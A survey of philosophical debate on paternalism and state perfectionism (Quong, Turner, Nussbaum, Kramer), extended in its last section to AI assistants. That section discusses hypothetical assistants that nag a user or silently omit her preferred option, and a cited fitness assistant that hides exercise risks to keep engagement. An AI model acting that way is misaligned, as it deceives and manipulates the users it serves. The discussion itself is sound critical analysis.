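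Quong can partly answer this, because he claims only that paternalism is presumptively wrong, and saving a life can outweigh the presumption. That explains why the friend may take the pills, but Birks was asking how serious the wrong is before anything is weighed against it. Suppose one woman hides her husband's cigarettes. Another hides the manuscript of the novel her husband has been writing for ten years, because the late nights are bad for his heart. Even if both husbands gain the same amount of health, the second seems to have much more to complain about. An autonomy-based account can explain this, since the novel is central to the life he has chosen. Mills similarly remarks that the moral-status argument has trouble accounting for such variety, because it relies on a low threshold of capacity. Quong treats the second moral power as something that competent adults simply have, so it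 is not obvious how, on his account, someone could deny it only slightly.

He could fix this by treating the insult as worse the more of a person's competence it denies, but then there would be only a slight presumption against the concert discount.

Birks also argues that the account is too narrow because it doesn't explain what is wrong with strong paternalism, which philosophers usually define as overriding a person's aims and not just his choice of means. One official might remind a keen stamp collector of auctions he keeps forgetting, while another tries to turn him into a music lover because the official thinks collecting stamps is a waste of a life. The second official is more objectionable, yet he may think the collector perfectly rational and well organised. Quong could answer that knowing what is worth pursuing is part of the capacity in question. That would bring the second official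 under the definition, but it wouldn't explain why he is worse than the first.

Sládeček thinks a different argument works better here, the best-judge argument that people know their own good better than anyone else does. This is false as a general claim, since a doctor may know more about your heart than you do, and Quong rejected the argument for reasons of this kind. But Sládeček would keep it for harmless personal pursuits. If someone finds that collecting stamps, or counting blades of grass for fifteen minutes a day, makes him calm and happy, outsiders have no better evidence with which to correct him. Sládeček calls this domain narrow and trivial, but it may matter more to perfectionists than he suggests, because many of their gentler policies concern things like how to spend a free evening.

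Another objection to Quong's definition is that it is too broad. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that if paternalism is presumptively wrong and we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world, the definition makes impossible demands on us. For example, a husband who tells his wife to take an umbrella, because she always forgets and gets soaked, is acting for her good on a poor view of her memory, and nobody could live with other people without having such thoughts about them.

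A neutralist can deny that we have any general duty to minimise wrongs. He can also say that a good enough reason justifies a presumptive wrong, and that keeping someone dry usually justifies a remark about an umbrella. Still, the definition makes so many ordinary kindnesses presumptive wrongs that we have some reason to doubt it.

Sládeček observes that Quong doesn't examine laws that bind everyone, such as those requiring seat belts and pension contributions, which most people would call paternalistic. Quong could say that the benefits outweigh the wrong, or that such laws are not paternalistic because citizens who respect one another would agree to them as fair rules for all. Sládeček is uncomfortable with both answers, because the first implies that these laws slight people, though they call nobody's moral powers into question, and the second puts seat-belt laws in the same class as traffic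 signs. If a seat-belt law doesn't insult drivers even though it carries a fine, it is hard to see why a cheap ticket should insult music lovers.

Quong's view is easier to defend now that he claims only a presumption against paternalism. De Marneffe had argued against an absolute ban, and Mills thinks it would be difficult to reject the more modest claim without denying the importance of moral equality. Turner rejects it, and adds that nobody knows how to weigh the supposed wrong against the benefits. A council can estimate how much a discount improves people's evenings, but it cannot tell how much improvement would outweigh a denial of moral status.

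### Paternalism at a distance

Wall once compared a friend who offers a man 50 dollars to visit a natural park, so that he might learn to appreciate its beauty, with a state that subsidises the visit for the same reason. He thought the friend's offer did not invade the man's autonomy, and concluded that the subsidy did not either. Quong answered that the friend at least acts on detailed knowledge of the man, while the state treats all its citizens as if none of them could learn to value nature without being paid.

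Turner thinks this is the wrong way round, and illustrates why with two letters. In the first case, a stranger puts free park tickets through random letterboxes, with a note saying that people in general don't appreciate nature enough. You find her eccentric and give the ticket to your cousin. In the second, the note says that you are one of several acquaintances whose indifference to nature she has noticed, and it includes enough detail to prove that she knows you. The second letter is far more unpleasant to receive, even though its writer is much better informed.

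Detailed knowledge can make things worse between friends too. We want our friends to see us roughly as we see ourselves, so it hurts to learn that one of them has been working around a flaw of ours. Good friends can sometimes do this tactfully, because they care how we will react and how it will affect the friendship. But Turner thinks the relationship, rather than what they know about us, makes their help bearable.

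A legislature that subsidises a park believes that some people would otherwise miss something good, but it doesn't know who they are or how many. Turner infers that it passes no judgment on anyone in particular, and that people experience its measures more as part of their surroundings than as someone's opinion of them. Treating everybody alike also protects those who do need the help. If the city gave discount cards only to residents with weak wills, anyone who saw a card would know why its holder had it.

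Turner links this to Ian Carter's notion of opacity respect, the idea that public institutions should take people as they present themselves and not grade their capacities. Carter concludes that the state should not evaluate its citizens' decisions at all, but Turner lets the state evaluate them in general, as long as it does not judge particular individuals.

Quong compared blanket paternalism to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unidentified member has committed a crime. Turner replies that the imprisonment violates innocent people's rights and uses a criterion that stigmatises them. Detaining everyone who was in the house at the time of a murder is not insulting in the same way, and a park subsidy doesn't violate anyone's rights.

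The argument from distance is convincing for a discount that everyone can use. It is weaker for a rule that is worded generally but has an obvious target. If a government gives food vouchers instead of cash to anyone below a certain income, it names no individual, but every recipient knows that the government distrusts how they spend money. Not being named is less of a comfort when the group is smaller and easier to recognise.

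### When contempt matters

Quong thinks paternalism is often also wrong because the person who interferes believes that the other lacks judgment or willpower but has no such doubts about herself. Turner replies that the state, unlike the people who run it, "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts." It has no temptations to resist, so it cannot think itself better than its citizens at resisting them.

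Ministers and civil servants can feel superior to the people whose choices they judge, but they need not. A councillor who keeps putting off her own dental check-ups, for example, may vote for a voucher scheme with herself in mind. Mills makes the same point in a footnote and adds that having a failing ourselves may help us spot it in others.

Turner doesn't treat contempt as harmless just because it is avoidable. Many of those who govern do look down on the governed, so citizens may reasonably suspect it when a policy rests on doubts about their choices. A government therefore has to avoid contempt and also give people grounds to believe that it has done so. This is a delicate task, because the advantage of distance depends on officials staying in the background. A minister who launches the cheap tickets with a speech about people who waste their lives in front of the television has thrown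 that advantage away. (Whether officials have any business taking an interest in Ruth's evenings is a separate complaint, about meddling.)

People's standing in one another's eyes, which Turner calls social status, also matters. A council's doubts about people can't take away their moral status, but can cost them their neighbours' respect. In a society already divided by class, a campaign about what poor families eat may confirm richer families' low opinion of them. Turner accepts that this could justify a presumption against paternalism in such a society. But that presumption would depend on how people happen to treat one another, and it gives us as much reason to change their attitudes as to drop the policy.

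This makes part of the dispute a question for social research. A discount that half the city uses is unlikely to lower anyone's standing, whereas vouchers for the poor may well. Quong wanted an objection to perfectionist policies that didn't depend on such findings, but if Turner is right, Quong is left with a weaker objection that depends on them.

### Someone who welcomes the push

Ruth, the resident whom the city's subsidy left worse off, values a concert at 25. Her neighbour Martin values it at 45 when he plans his week, but by the evening he is tired and it feels worth only 25. At the full price of 40, neither goes. When the city taxes each of them 10 and cuts the price to 20, both go. Ruth ends up 5 worse off. Martin ends up 15 better off by the value he gave the concert when planning, which is the judgment he stands by. He is grateful, because he has said for years that he needs a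 push.

The box office can't tell Ruth from Martin, since both stay away at 40 and attend at 20. If the city cut the price because it expected residents to choose badly, Quong's definition applies to both. It is hard to see how the city demeans Martin by believing what he says about himself, and even if it does, his 15 may well outweigh the slight. Ruth has no such weakness. She stayed at home because she preferred her 40 to a concert, and the city has treated that preference as a failing. Quong can say that the city slights her in helping Martin.

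On Turner's view, the city correctly believes that some residents are like Martin, and it has no opinion of Ruth. She can complain about the 5, as she might about paying for a road she never uses, but a true belief about other people doesn't insult her. On an autonomy-based account, the discount helps Martin live by his own priorities. It doesn't help Ruth in this way, but a cheap ticket that she is free to ignore does her autonomy little damage.

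Those who think officials may not act on doubts about a person's choices can still accept such action when the person consents to it. Martin has authority over his evenings, so he can ask for the help, and Ruth can decline it. A season ticket would let them do this without any tax. If Martin pays 40 for his seat in January, he has already spent the money by the night of the concert, so he goes because an evening that feels worth 25 is better than one at home. He ends up 5 better off. Ruth doesn't buy a ticket and loses nothing.

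The other 10 that Martin gains from the subsidy has nothing to do with willpower. He pays 30 in all, counting the tax, for a seat that costs 40 to provide, and residents like Tom, who never attend, cover the rest. His weak will can justify helping him keep to his plans, but it doesn't explain why Tom should help pay for his seat.

A perfectionist may reply that people who put off going to concerts will also put off buying season tickets, so cheap seats reach many whom a voluntary scheme would miss. That is no doubt true of some people, but a resident who never signs up may be putting it off, like Martin, or may not want to go, like Ruth. If the council assumes he is putting it off, that is probably because it thinks concerts are worth going to.

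## 2017 to 2022: whether official endorsement is an insult or meddling

A council that thinks concerts are worth going to could say so and leave the prices alone. It might proclaim a Year of Music, add a song a week to the school curriculum or put up posters. Suppose the posters cost 1,000. Each of the city's 100,000 residents pays 0.01, a ticket still costs 40, and Ruth still stays at home. She can hardly complain about the tax, and the council hasn't changed the terms of her choice. If she has a serious complaint, it must be about what the council said, or about the council taking an interest in how she spends her evenings. Martha Nussbaum makes the first kind of complaint, objecting to what a government tells its citizens when it ranks their ways of life. Matthew Kramer makes the second, because he thinks taking such an interest is unworthy of a government even when it insults nobody.

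### Second-class citizens

Nussbaum made her argument in a 2011 article on Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz. The article grew out of a discussion with Raz in Chicago, as she explains in *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte I)* (2016), a Spanish translation. Raz's account of autonomy requires people to accept moral pluralism, the view that many incompatible ways of life are all morally good. A nun who believes that there is only one right way to live would therefore have to hear from her own government that she is mistaken. Tomaštík and Baroš explain that Nussbaum doesn't deny that pluralism may be true, but thinks a state may not base its policies on it because many reasonable people reject it.

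Nussbaum's test of who is reasonable is purely ethical. Someone who believes in astrology or the Holy Trinity passes if she respects other people, and Nussbaum thinks the state should not judge the quality of her thinking. If the state endorses a doctrine that some conscientious citizens cannot accept, Nussbaum argues, they will feel like second-class citizens. She calls it "expressive subordination" when a state denies that someone's deepest commitments are reasonable. In her view, committing the state to a secular philosophy is as much an establishment as committing it to a church.

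An established church is a good comparison for official praise of a way of life. Suppose a country's constitution declares Christianity the one true faith, but the church receives no taxes, nobody has to attend, and Jews and Muslims have every legal right Christians have. Most liberals would still think the declaration treats Jews and Muslims as something like guests in their own country. A perfectionist who agrees has to explain why official praise for a way of life is different.

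Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, answers that no adequate account of respect can ignore how well people reason. Tomaštík and Baroš side with Wall. They are willing to call any official preference between doctrines a kind of subordination, but they say that it subordinates one doctrine to another, and that calling an unreasonable commitment unreasonable need not show disrespect for the person who holds it.

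School science lessons give this reply some support. A teacher who explains that the planets don't affect anyone's love life is telling an astrologer's son that his mother is wrong, but few people think the lesson makes the mother a second-class citizen. Nussbaum could say that the teacher is talking about planets, not judging the mother's reasonableness or way of life. That distinction is fair, but the boy can infer such a judgment from the lesson himself, so a state can evidently contradict what people believe without degrading them.

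### What an endorsement may express

When a government praises one pursuit over another, listeners may hear any of these claims:

- The option is worse. An evening of television, say, is less worthwhile than an evening of music.
- The people who choose it are worse. They are lazy, coarse or stupid.
- Those people count for less. Their interests or opinions deserve less weight when the government makes its decisions.

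Saying that some people have chosen a worse option doesn't imply that they count for less, and only the claim that they count for less denies their equal standing as citizens. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking is bad for him does so because his life matters, and she doesn't think it matters less than a non-smoker's. A perfectionist council can likewise say that it cares how Ruth spends her evenings because she is as important as anyone else in the city.

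This perfectionist reply is correct about logical implication, but people often express things that their words don't imply. If a headmaster thanks every member of staff by name except the cleaner, he has said nothing about her, but she will still draw a conclusion from the omission. What an official statement expresses depends partly on who makes it, to whom, and how the government has treated those people before. Hurt feelings alone can't show that a statement is insulting, or one easily offended resident could veto any proclamation. A fairer test is whether someone who knew the background would have good reason to conclude that the officials give some citizens less weight than others.

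### Secular lives and a reading campaign

Suppose a government proclaims that secular lives are better than religious ones, without closing any places of worship or changing anyone's rights. Read literally, the proclamation is only about which way of life is better, but a Muslim mother has good reason to think it implies more.

Her faith shapes how she raises her children, mourns her parents and spends her money, so the government has told her that much of her life is a mistake. She also depends on officials for other decisions. If she and her secular husband separate, a family court may have to decide where the children live, and a court that took the proclamation seriously would have a reason to prefer the father. The government can promise to keep its opinion out of such cases, but perfectionists believe that the state may act on its judgments about good lives, so they can't dismiss her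 worry as silly.

She also has a complaint that doesn't depend on being insulted. If an atheist society had put up the same notice, she would have walked past it. But a government claims to speak for the public, which includes her, so it has announced in her name that her own way of life is inferior. The shared-grounds claim applies here too, even though hardly any money is involved.

Many perfectionists would oppose the proclamation too. Moderate perfectionists such as Chan refuse to rank comprehensive doctrines. Tomaštík and Baroš, following Raz, say that a state may not arbitrarily prefer one valuable way of life to another, and that a campaign against a doctrine might damage its followers' well-being or destabilise society. These are sensible reasons for restraint, but the rule against arbitrary preference applies only if religious lives are valuable. An official who sincerely thought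 they weren't would have only the possible harm as a reason for restraint, and a mild proclamation might not do much harm.

If the council puts posters on its buses saying that a good novel is one of life's great pleasures, a man who never reads can disagree without feeling that the council has rejected him. People rarely avoid reading as a matter of creed, and a court is unlikely to hold it against him in a custody case. The poster also doesn't say that his own pastimes are worse, since the council could praise reading one month and gardening the next.

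Slightly different wording could change this. A poster that says "Don't be a couch potato" is about people rather than books. One that says readers make better citizens comes close to saying that non-readers make worse ones. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, so a slogan linking reading to citizenship might mean something there that it wouldn't in Norway. An adult who never learned to read may feel ashamed whatever the poster says, although the council could help by including a phone number for free lessons.

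The perfectionist reply therefore works best when the pursuit is a small part of people's lives and the government has no record of mistreating people who don't take part in it.

### The village busybody

Kramer's objection in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), which Tahzib examines closely in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019), would apply even to carefully worded endorsements. Most critics of perfectionism focus on how it treats citizens, but Kramer focuses on what it does to the government. He had taken the same approach to torture. It is hard to explain why torture is always wrong by considering only the victim, because one victim may be physically unable to feel pain and another may have committed such monstrous crimes that, on some theories of punishment, he deserves to suffer. Kramer therefore argues that torture stains the moral integrity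 of the torturers and the state they serve. He thinks perfectionist policies can likewise disrespect no citizen and still be wrong because they damage the government's own integrity.

Kramer's target is edificatory perfectionism, the kind that aims to improve citizens' lives, and he counts Raz and Wall among its defenders. He compares an edificatory government to a village busybody who gives her neighbours "boxes of delicious homemade fudge" to encourage them to live properly. She keeps track of how they behave and lectures or shuns those who fall short, although their conduct affects her only by pleasing or offending her. Kramer calls her outlook the quidnunc mentality, after an old word for a nosy gossip.

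Kramer finds two faults in the busybody. She exalts herself by assuming that she may press other people to change habits that concern only them, and she abases herself by making her own satisfaction depend on whether they listen. Kramer argues that a government that tries to improve its citizens has the same faults, and that they are worse in a government. Such a government claims a say in private pursuits and makes its own success depend on whether citizens take up those it recommends.

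Kramer's objection covers persuasion as well as force, since the busybody may use either coercion or "vehement exhortation". He allows a government to give people information and to maintain fair conditions for informed decisions. The council may therefore print the library's opening hours on a poster, but it acts like the busybody if it urges people to read because novels will enrich their lives, even if every resident likes the poster.

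Kramer considers this wrong always and everywhere, and says it deprives the resulting laws of moral legitimacy. The council can't defend itself by pointing out how modest its members are, because Kramer's claim is about the policy and not their feelings. He attributes to a policy the outlook that makes most sense of it, much as lawyers attribute a purpose to a statute without asking what each legislator intended.

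### Public excellence and self-respect

Kramer still wants governments to fund the arts. Under his own aspirational perfectionism, they would do so for the sake of citizens' warranted self-respect. In *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect*, he argues that cheap tickets bring in audiences who help some musicians produce outstanding work. These achievements make the society more admirable, which gives its citizens better grounds for thinking well of themselves as members of it.

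On this view, the council wants Ruth at the concert for the musicians' sake. If she comes to love Brahms, that is a welcome by-product. But if refining her taste is even one of the council's aims, Kramer considers the policy tainted. Whether a medal for a poet is acceptable therefore depends on why the council gives it. The council may give it to reward a great achievement and encourage others to attempt one, but not to improve people by getting more of them to read poetry.

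Tom, who never goes to concerts, may wonder what somebody else's violin playing has to do with his self-respect. Kramer answers with familiar cases of pride in other people's achievements. Nonreligious people in York can feel better about themselves because they live near the Minster, and American Midwesterners who never went to college take pride in their state universities. He admits that such feelings could be common but unwarranted. One worry is that Tom would be taking credit for music he didn't play. Kramer accepts that some people fool themselves in this way but thinks the worry is easy to answer, since a woman can be proud of her sister's medal without imagining that she won it herself.

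Kramer's claim that a society's excellence is necessary for its members' warranted self-respect is harder to accept. It seems wrong to say that a conscientious nurse in a poor country with no famous orchestra, university or cathedral has weaker grounds for self-respect than an equally conscientious nurse in Vienna. Kramer can reply that societies may excel in many ways, and that the poorer country may have admirable traditions of hospitality or storytelling. But the more kinds of excellence he counts, the less any city needs an orchestra for its residents' self-respect to be warranted.

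Aspirational perfectionism avoids the poor-judge claim, since the council needs no opinion about how well Ruth chooses, but it is still open to the shared-grounds claim. Tom can reasonably say that his self-respect rests on his work and friendships, not on the orchestra. The committee that awards the medal must also decide whose poems are best, which is the kind of judgment Rawls wanted to keep out of public decisions.

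Tahzib doubts that Kramer's view is perfectionist at all. Neutralists have long accepted that a neutral value may justify spending on the arts, as Dworkin did when he appealed to fairness between generations. Rawls also treated self-respect as something every citizen needs, whatever her plans, so Tahzib would classify Kramer as a neutralist. This seems right if perfectionism means promoting ways of life because they are good. Kramer's government has no view about whether Tom should listen to music. But it does have a view about which music is excellent, and a strict neutralist will object to that.

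### Whose business it is

Perfectionists took up the label that was meant to embarrass them. In a 2018 symposium on Kramer's book in *The American Journal of Jurisprudence*, the perfectionist George Sher titled his contribution "Confessions of a Quidnunc". Tahzib, whose perfectionism includes the value of excellence in the definition of a reasonable citizen, wrote the most detailed reply. He also devoted a chapter of *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022) to the busybody.

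Tahzib's main charge in the 2019 essay is that Kramer begs the question. A busybody interferes in matters that are none of her business. Tahzib agrees with Raz and Wall, who have argued at length that governments have duties to help citizens live well. If the state has a duty to steer people away from a life wasted in front of the television, then their viewing is the state's business, and the state is more like a local magistrate than a village gossip. Kramer can't assume there is no such duty, because that is what the two sides disagree about. *Liberal Perfectionism, Moral Integrity, and Self-Respect*, by Paul Billingham and Anthony Taylor, makes the same point.

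The charge is sound, but it helps only perfectionists who claim a duty. A council that calls its reading campaign an extra it owes to nobody hasn't explained why residents' reading is any of its business. Even Raz's duty to provide good options may not cover such a campaign, since a council can fulfil it by keeping a well-stocked library open. A poster telling residents to use the library adds an option only for those who didn't know it was there. To defend the poster as a duty, a perfectionist needs something closer to Tahzib's claim that the state should steer people, and neutralists will find that claim much easier to reject.

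Neutralists can also use the charge. If Quong is right that citizens with fair shares don't owe one another help with flourishing, Kramer's description of the busybody may fit a government that offers such help anyway. The description then adds to an argument that neutralists have already won on other grounds.

In written comments replying to Tahzib, Kramer argued that, beyond preventing harm and maintaining society's basic institutions, a government shows its ethical strength by how much it can safely ignore. Because citizens' warranted self-respect depends partly on that strength, he argued, a duty to edify them would work against the government's duty to secure the conditions for self-respect.

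Tahzib asks what the government is supposed to be safe from. If it is safe as long as society doesn't collapse, it can also ignore a great deal of social injustice, which Kramer wouldn't want. If it is safe as long as no important value is at stake, perfectionists will say that a wasted life involves such a value. Perhaps Kramer means that the government may ignore whatever doesn't harm other people, but we often need to know what people owe one another before we can say who has harmed whom. A father who doesn't feed his children harms them, but he doesn't harm a stranger's children by not feeding them, because he has a duty only to his own. If governments have a duty to help citizens flourish, then neglecting it may count as harm too, as Raz held.

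These questions help perfectionists defend their position by showing that the eagle doesn't rule out a duty to edify, but they don't show that such a duty exists.

Kramer also argued against those who say that promoting autonomy is a matter of justice. He thought they would no longer be perfectionists, because they would either agree with Rawls or disagree with him only about which goods a just society should distribute. Tahzib answers that Wall, for one, wants the state to promote the appreciation of high art and discourage drug use because these policies help people flourish, which is not Rawls's aim. This answer keeps Wall's view distinct from Rawls's, but it leaves the duty open to the shared-grounds claim.

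Tahzib also mentions several weaknesses that he doesn't press. A man who is pleased when he persuades a colleague to eat better food has hardly abased himself. Someone who gives to famine relief in a spirit of self-congratulation has a flawed character, but she was still permitted to give. And even if meddling is a vice, improving many people's lives might be important enough to excuse it. Perfectionists who claim no duty can make these points, though they can't make the charge of question-begging. The points make an absolute ban on edification look excessive, but a milder complaint about officious governments could survive them.

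The point about the self-satisfied donor is also relevant to Quong's argument. If a bad attitude doesn't make a good deed impermissible, it isn't obvious why a low opinion of people's choices should. But Quong, like Kramer, can reply that his charge is about a policy's rationale.

In a footnote, Tahzib adds that busybodies appoint themselves, while elected governments can have a mandate to support things like opera and galleries. This answers the charge of presumption well, but it does not answer Nussbaum's objection, because voters could also give a government a mandate to declare their religion superior.

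He ends by suggesting that perfectionism may instead express a genuine wish to see other people flourish. He quotes Martin Luther King on how closely people's lives are bound together, and wonders whether neutralism has more in common with Scrooge, or with Cain asking if he is his brother's keeper. This is his weakest reply. A neutral state may feed, house and educate its citizens generously, so neutralism need not resemble Scrooge's miserliness. The woman with the fudge could also sincerely say that she only wants her neighbours to flourish.

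## 2024 to 2026: AI assistants that endorse some pursuits over others

Ruth is more likely to ask an AI assistant than her council how to spend an evening. The assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, may recommend a television series, mention a concert, or tell her that she watches too much television. Nobody taxes her to fund this advice, and it comes from a company rather than a government. Some premises of the neutralist objection therefore fail, but others may hold better for an assistant than they did for cheap tickets.

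### Assistants and good lives

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should build assistants that improve users' lives or only ones that don't make them worse. The group, most of whom worked at Google, rules out harm but takes no position on whether assistants should raise everyone's well-being above a baseline. It advises developers not to impose one conception of well-being on every culture, and expects them to keep being asked "Who gave you the right to decide?", which applies the shared-grounds claim to a company.

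Later work leans both toward perfectionism and toward the neutralist objection. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is about designing AI to support human flourishing. It leaves open when an assistant may resist what a user wants now for the sake of her longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define that good. *SIGMA* (2026) contains part of a model specification, a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Under the specification, the model should treat users as intelligent adults, and withholding help on the assumption that someone can't handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Even if the assumption is correct about Ruth, withholding help may still be disrespectful to her, which is close to Quong's complaint.

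No published work appears to apply Quong's argument directly to AI assistants. The following case is hypothetical and doesn't come from any of these writers.

### Ruth asks for a series

Ruth asks her assistant for a series to watch tonight. It could respond in four ways:

- (a) It recommends three series.
- (b) It recommends three series and mentions that an orchestra is playing nearby at eight.
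- (c) It urges her to go to the concert, because her viewing history suggests that she watches too much television.
- (d) It recommends three series but leaves out the one she would like best, because she would probably stay up until two watching it.

Answer (a) affects what Ruth does, since some series has to come first on the list. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* describes the work of Jonathan Stray, a researcher who argues that a machine trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to keep them from changing their minds. But neutralists mostly care about reasons, not effects. Ruth asked for something good to watch, so she wanted an opinion about which series are good. She has no complaint under Nozick's test, Kramer's comparison with a busybody, or Quong's judgmental definition, on which paternalism is acting for someone's good out of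 a low opinion of their choices.

Answer (b) adds a fact, and telling Ruth a fact doesn't imply that she would use it badly. By Nozick's test, the answer would manipulate her only if she preferred her situation before she heard it, and she would hardly prefer not to know about the concert. Kramer allows even governments to inform people. *Technology, Recommendation and Design*, which is about philosophers who advise the public on technology, grants that recommendations about the good life are paternalistic on one definition but argues that the worry about paternalism is unfounded.

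Repetition or payment could change this verdict. If Ruth has ignored thirty such suggestions, the thirty-first is probably there because someone thinks she ought to go. If the orchestra paid for the mention, the company isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't trying to do her good. But it misleads her if it hides the payment.

Answer (c) meets both clauses of Quong's definition if the developer designed the assistant to act for Ruth's good based on that view of her habits. Whether the answer also manipulates her depends on how the assistant urges her to go. At the full price of 40, going would leave Ruth 15 worse off than staying in. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells her that the soloist is about to retire, and she now values the concert at 45. She goes, ends up 5 better off than if she had stayed in, and has no reason to regret asking. Gabriel and colleagues call this rational persuasion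 and think it is generally unproblematic because it respects a person's ability to reason.

Now suppose the assistant interrupts her series every ten minutes to remark on how much she watches. If this takes 20 off the value of her evening at home, she is better off going to the concert and losing 15. She would rather have had the evening without the interruptions, so the assistant has manipulated her by Nozick's test. But she could also turn the assistant off, so such pestering works only on people who need it for something else or don't know how to stop it.

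Even honest persuasion may be inappropriate when it concerns a major life choice. Gabriel and colleagues discuss Farbod Akhlaghi's view that people have a right to find out for themselves who they will become through choices such as a career or parenthood. An assistant that argued Ruth into leaving her job to study the cello might infringe this right even if all its arguments were good, though persuading her to attend a concert seems unlikely to.

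The busybody charge fits (c) well. Kramer's charge was about the outlook that makes sense of a policy, so it can apply even if an assistant has no feelings to invest in Ruth's behaviour. A company that measured its success by how many users it got off the sofa would have much the same outlook as the woman with the fudge. Perfectionists answered Kramer by claiming that governments have a duty to help citizens live well, but a company can't give this answer. By selling Ruth an assistant, it takes on a duty to provide what she paid for, which may not include opinions about how she spends her evenings.

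Answer (d) resembles what *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) calls unjustified paternalism, in which someone replaces a person's options with a set he regards as best for her, without adequately justifying the change. The missing series is still available on Ruth's streaming service, but she can't choose it if she hasn't heard of it. If she would have valued it at 30 and values the best series on the list at 12, the omission leaves her 18 worse off.

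By Nozick's test this is manipulation, since Ruth watches something she otherwise wouldn't and would rather have had the full list. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that hides the risks of excessive exercise to keep its user engaged. Ruth's assistant has a kinder purpose, since she may well be glad of the sleep, but it still prevents her from weighing the series against the sleep. Kramer's busybody never does this to her neighbours.

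Any list of three leaves out thousands of series, so the omission alone can't be what is wrong with (d). Ruth expects the assistant to leave out things she would dislike, but not the series she would like best. The developer couldn't let the assistant explain why it left that series out without spoiling the plan, because she would then ask for the title.

### Martin asks for a push

Martin still plans to go to concerts and is still too tired to go when the evening comes. In January he tells his assistant to get him out of the house whenever he asks for a series to watch on a weeknight. On the night of the concert, he asks for a series.

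Answer (a) is now wrong for Martin, because it gives him what he wants at seven o'clock instead of what he asked for in January. Answer (b) is harmless but probably too weak, since he never lacked information. Answer (c) follows his instruction, and the low opinion of his willpower is his own. By his January judgment the concert is worth 45, which is 5 more than the ticket costs, so he has no reason to prefer an evening without the push. The busybody charge also fails, because he asked for the push, much as a client books a personal trainer.

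Answer (d) needs separate permission, because a man who asks for a push hasn't asked anyone to hide things from him. He could give that permission by asking, for instance, never to hear about a series with more than six episodes. If he later asks whether the list is complete, the assistant should still tell him that it isn't, because he hasn't agreed to be lied to.

*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe 2023) draws a distinction that helps to separate the two users. Internal paternalism corrects a judgment that is mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self. External paternalism relies on a standard from outside that outlook. Urging Martin to go is internal, while urging Ruth to go because music is better than television is external. But a company can make almost any interference look internal by claiming that it serves the user's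 ideal self. It could say, for example, that Ruth's ideal self loves Brahms. Martin's instruction is much better evidence of what he wants than a theory about his true self.

The box office couldn't tell Ruth from Martin, but an assistant can ask. A council could say that its discount had to reach everyone to help people like Martin, but a developer can't use that excuse for pushing Ruth. Gabriel and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant should benefit people when they ask for it and in the way they expect.

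*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes an optional mode for users who want this kind of help. Providers would state what the mode is for, justify any pushback and let users override it. The paper defends the mode by comparing it to a good parent, who doesn't agree to every request for candy, and a good mentor, who doesn't praise every idea. Neutralists will object to the parent comparison because it treats adults like children. The mentor comparison is better, at least if the protégé chose the mentor.

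The right to override is a problem because Martin will be most tempted to use it when he most needs the push. Without it, though, the assistant would enforce plans he made in January, when he didn't know he would have a cold tonight. One compromise would let him refuse on any evening but make him wait until the next morning to cancel the whole arrangement.

### Whose low opinion it is

Quong's definition of paternalism requires a motive, and it is unclear whether an assistant has motives. For example, Gabriel and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend to deceive people. But Quong's charge in 2014 was about the justification for a policy, so we can ask the developer why it designed the assistant to behave as in (c). If the developer answers that many users watch more television than is good for them and can't stop, then the developer, rather than the assistant, has a low opinion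 of these users.

The assistant applies the developer's opinion about users in general to Ruth's own viewing history and reports the result to her by name, much like the acquaintance who had noticed your indifference to nature. The developer therefore lacks the advantage that *Paternalism at a Distance* claimed for the state, whose judgments are about people in general. By that paper's reasoning, a personalised assistant should be more offensive than a law.

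It may not feel that way to Ruth if no human has looked at how she spends her evenings. Someone who would be embarrassed to buy a certain medicine from a neighbour may be happy to buy it from a machine. How much comfort Ruth can take from this depends on whether the company keeps its conclusions about her private.

Sometimes an assistant discourages a pursuit that nobody at the company has an opinion about. Developers often train assistants on the preferences of raters, people who compare possible answers and choose the better one. Gabriel and colleagues note that these preferences may affect how an assistant treats people quite unlike the raters. If the raters happened to like answers that sounded health-conscious, the assistant might nag Ruth about television even though nobody at the company had a view on it. It would be odd to say that someone had insulted her. But once the company notices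 the nagging and decides to keep it, the nagging becomes its policy, just as a council becomes responsible for an inherited subsidy by renewing it.

*Antagonistic AI* (2024) argues that companies steer users towards "ethically preferable" choices as much to shield themselves from legal and political criticism as to protect users. Insofar as a company is protecting itself, it isn't acting paternalistically in Quong's sense. But self-protection doesn't rule out paternalism if the company also has a low opinion of its users' judgment, because that opinion need only be part of the motive.

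### What assistants express and whether people listen

Researchers have begun to study which values assistants express in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and arranged the values found there in a hierarchy. Such a study can show that an assistant tends to praise some things more than others, but researchers can't tell whether it is pushing users towards those things without also knowing what the users wanted.

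*AI and My Values* (2026) examined how well models infer what users want from life. Twenty participants each sent about 160 messages to a chatbot over eight or more sessions and then had a two-hour interview. The models tended to overstate how much participants valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. A sample of 20 is too small to establish how common this error is. If common, it is a problem for any developer who hopes to serve users' ideal selves. For example, if a woman watches the same programme with her mother every night because the family always has, her assistant might tell her to get out and do something for herself.

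People do seem to act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, the participants' well-being didn't improve as a result. This is awkward for perfectionists, because their case for gentle steering depends on it doing people some good. But the assistant in the research may not have been designed to promote good lives, so the finding doesn't show that one designed to do so would fail.

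*Tailored to you* also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice. This suggests that users respond partly to reasons, as rational persuasion requires, although a good justification can also make bad advice more persuasive.

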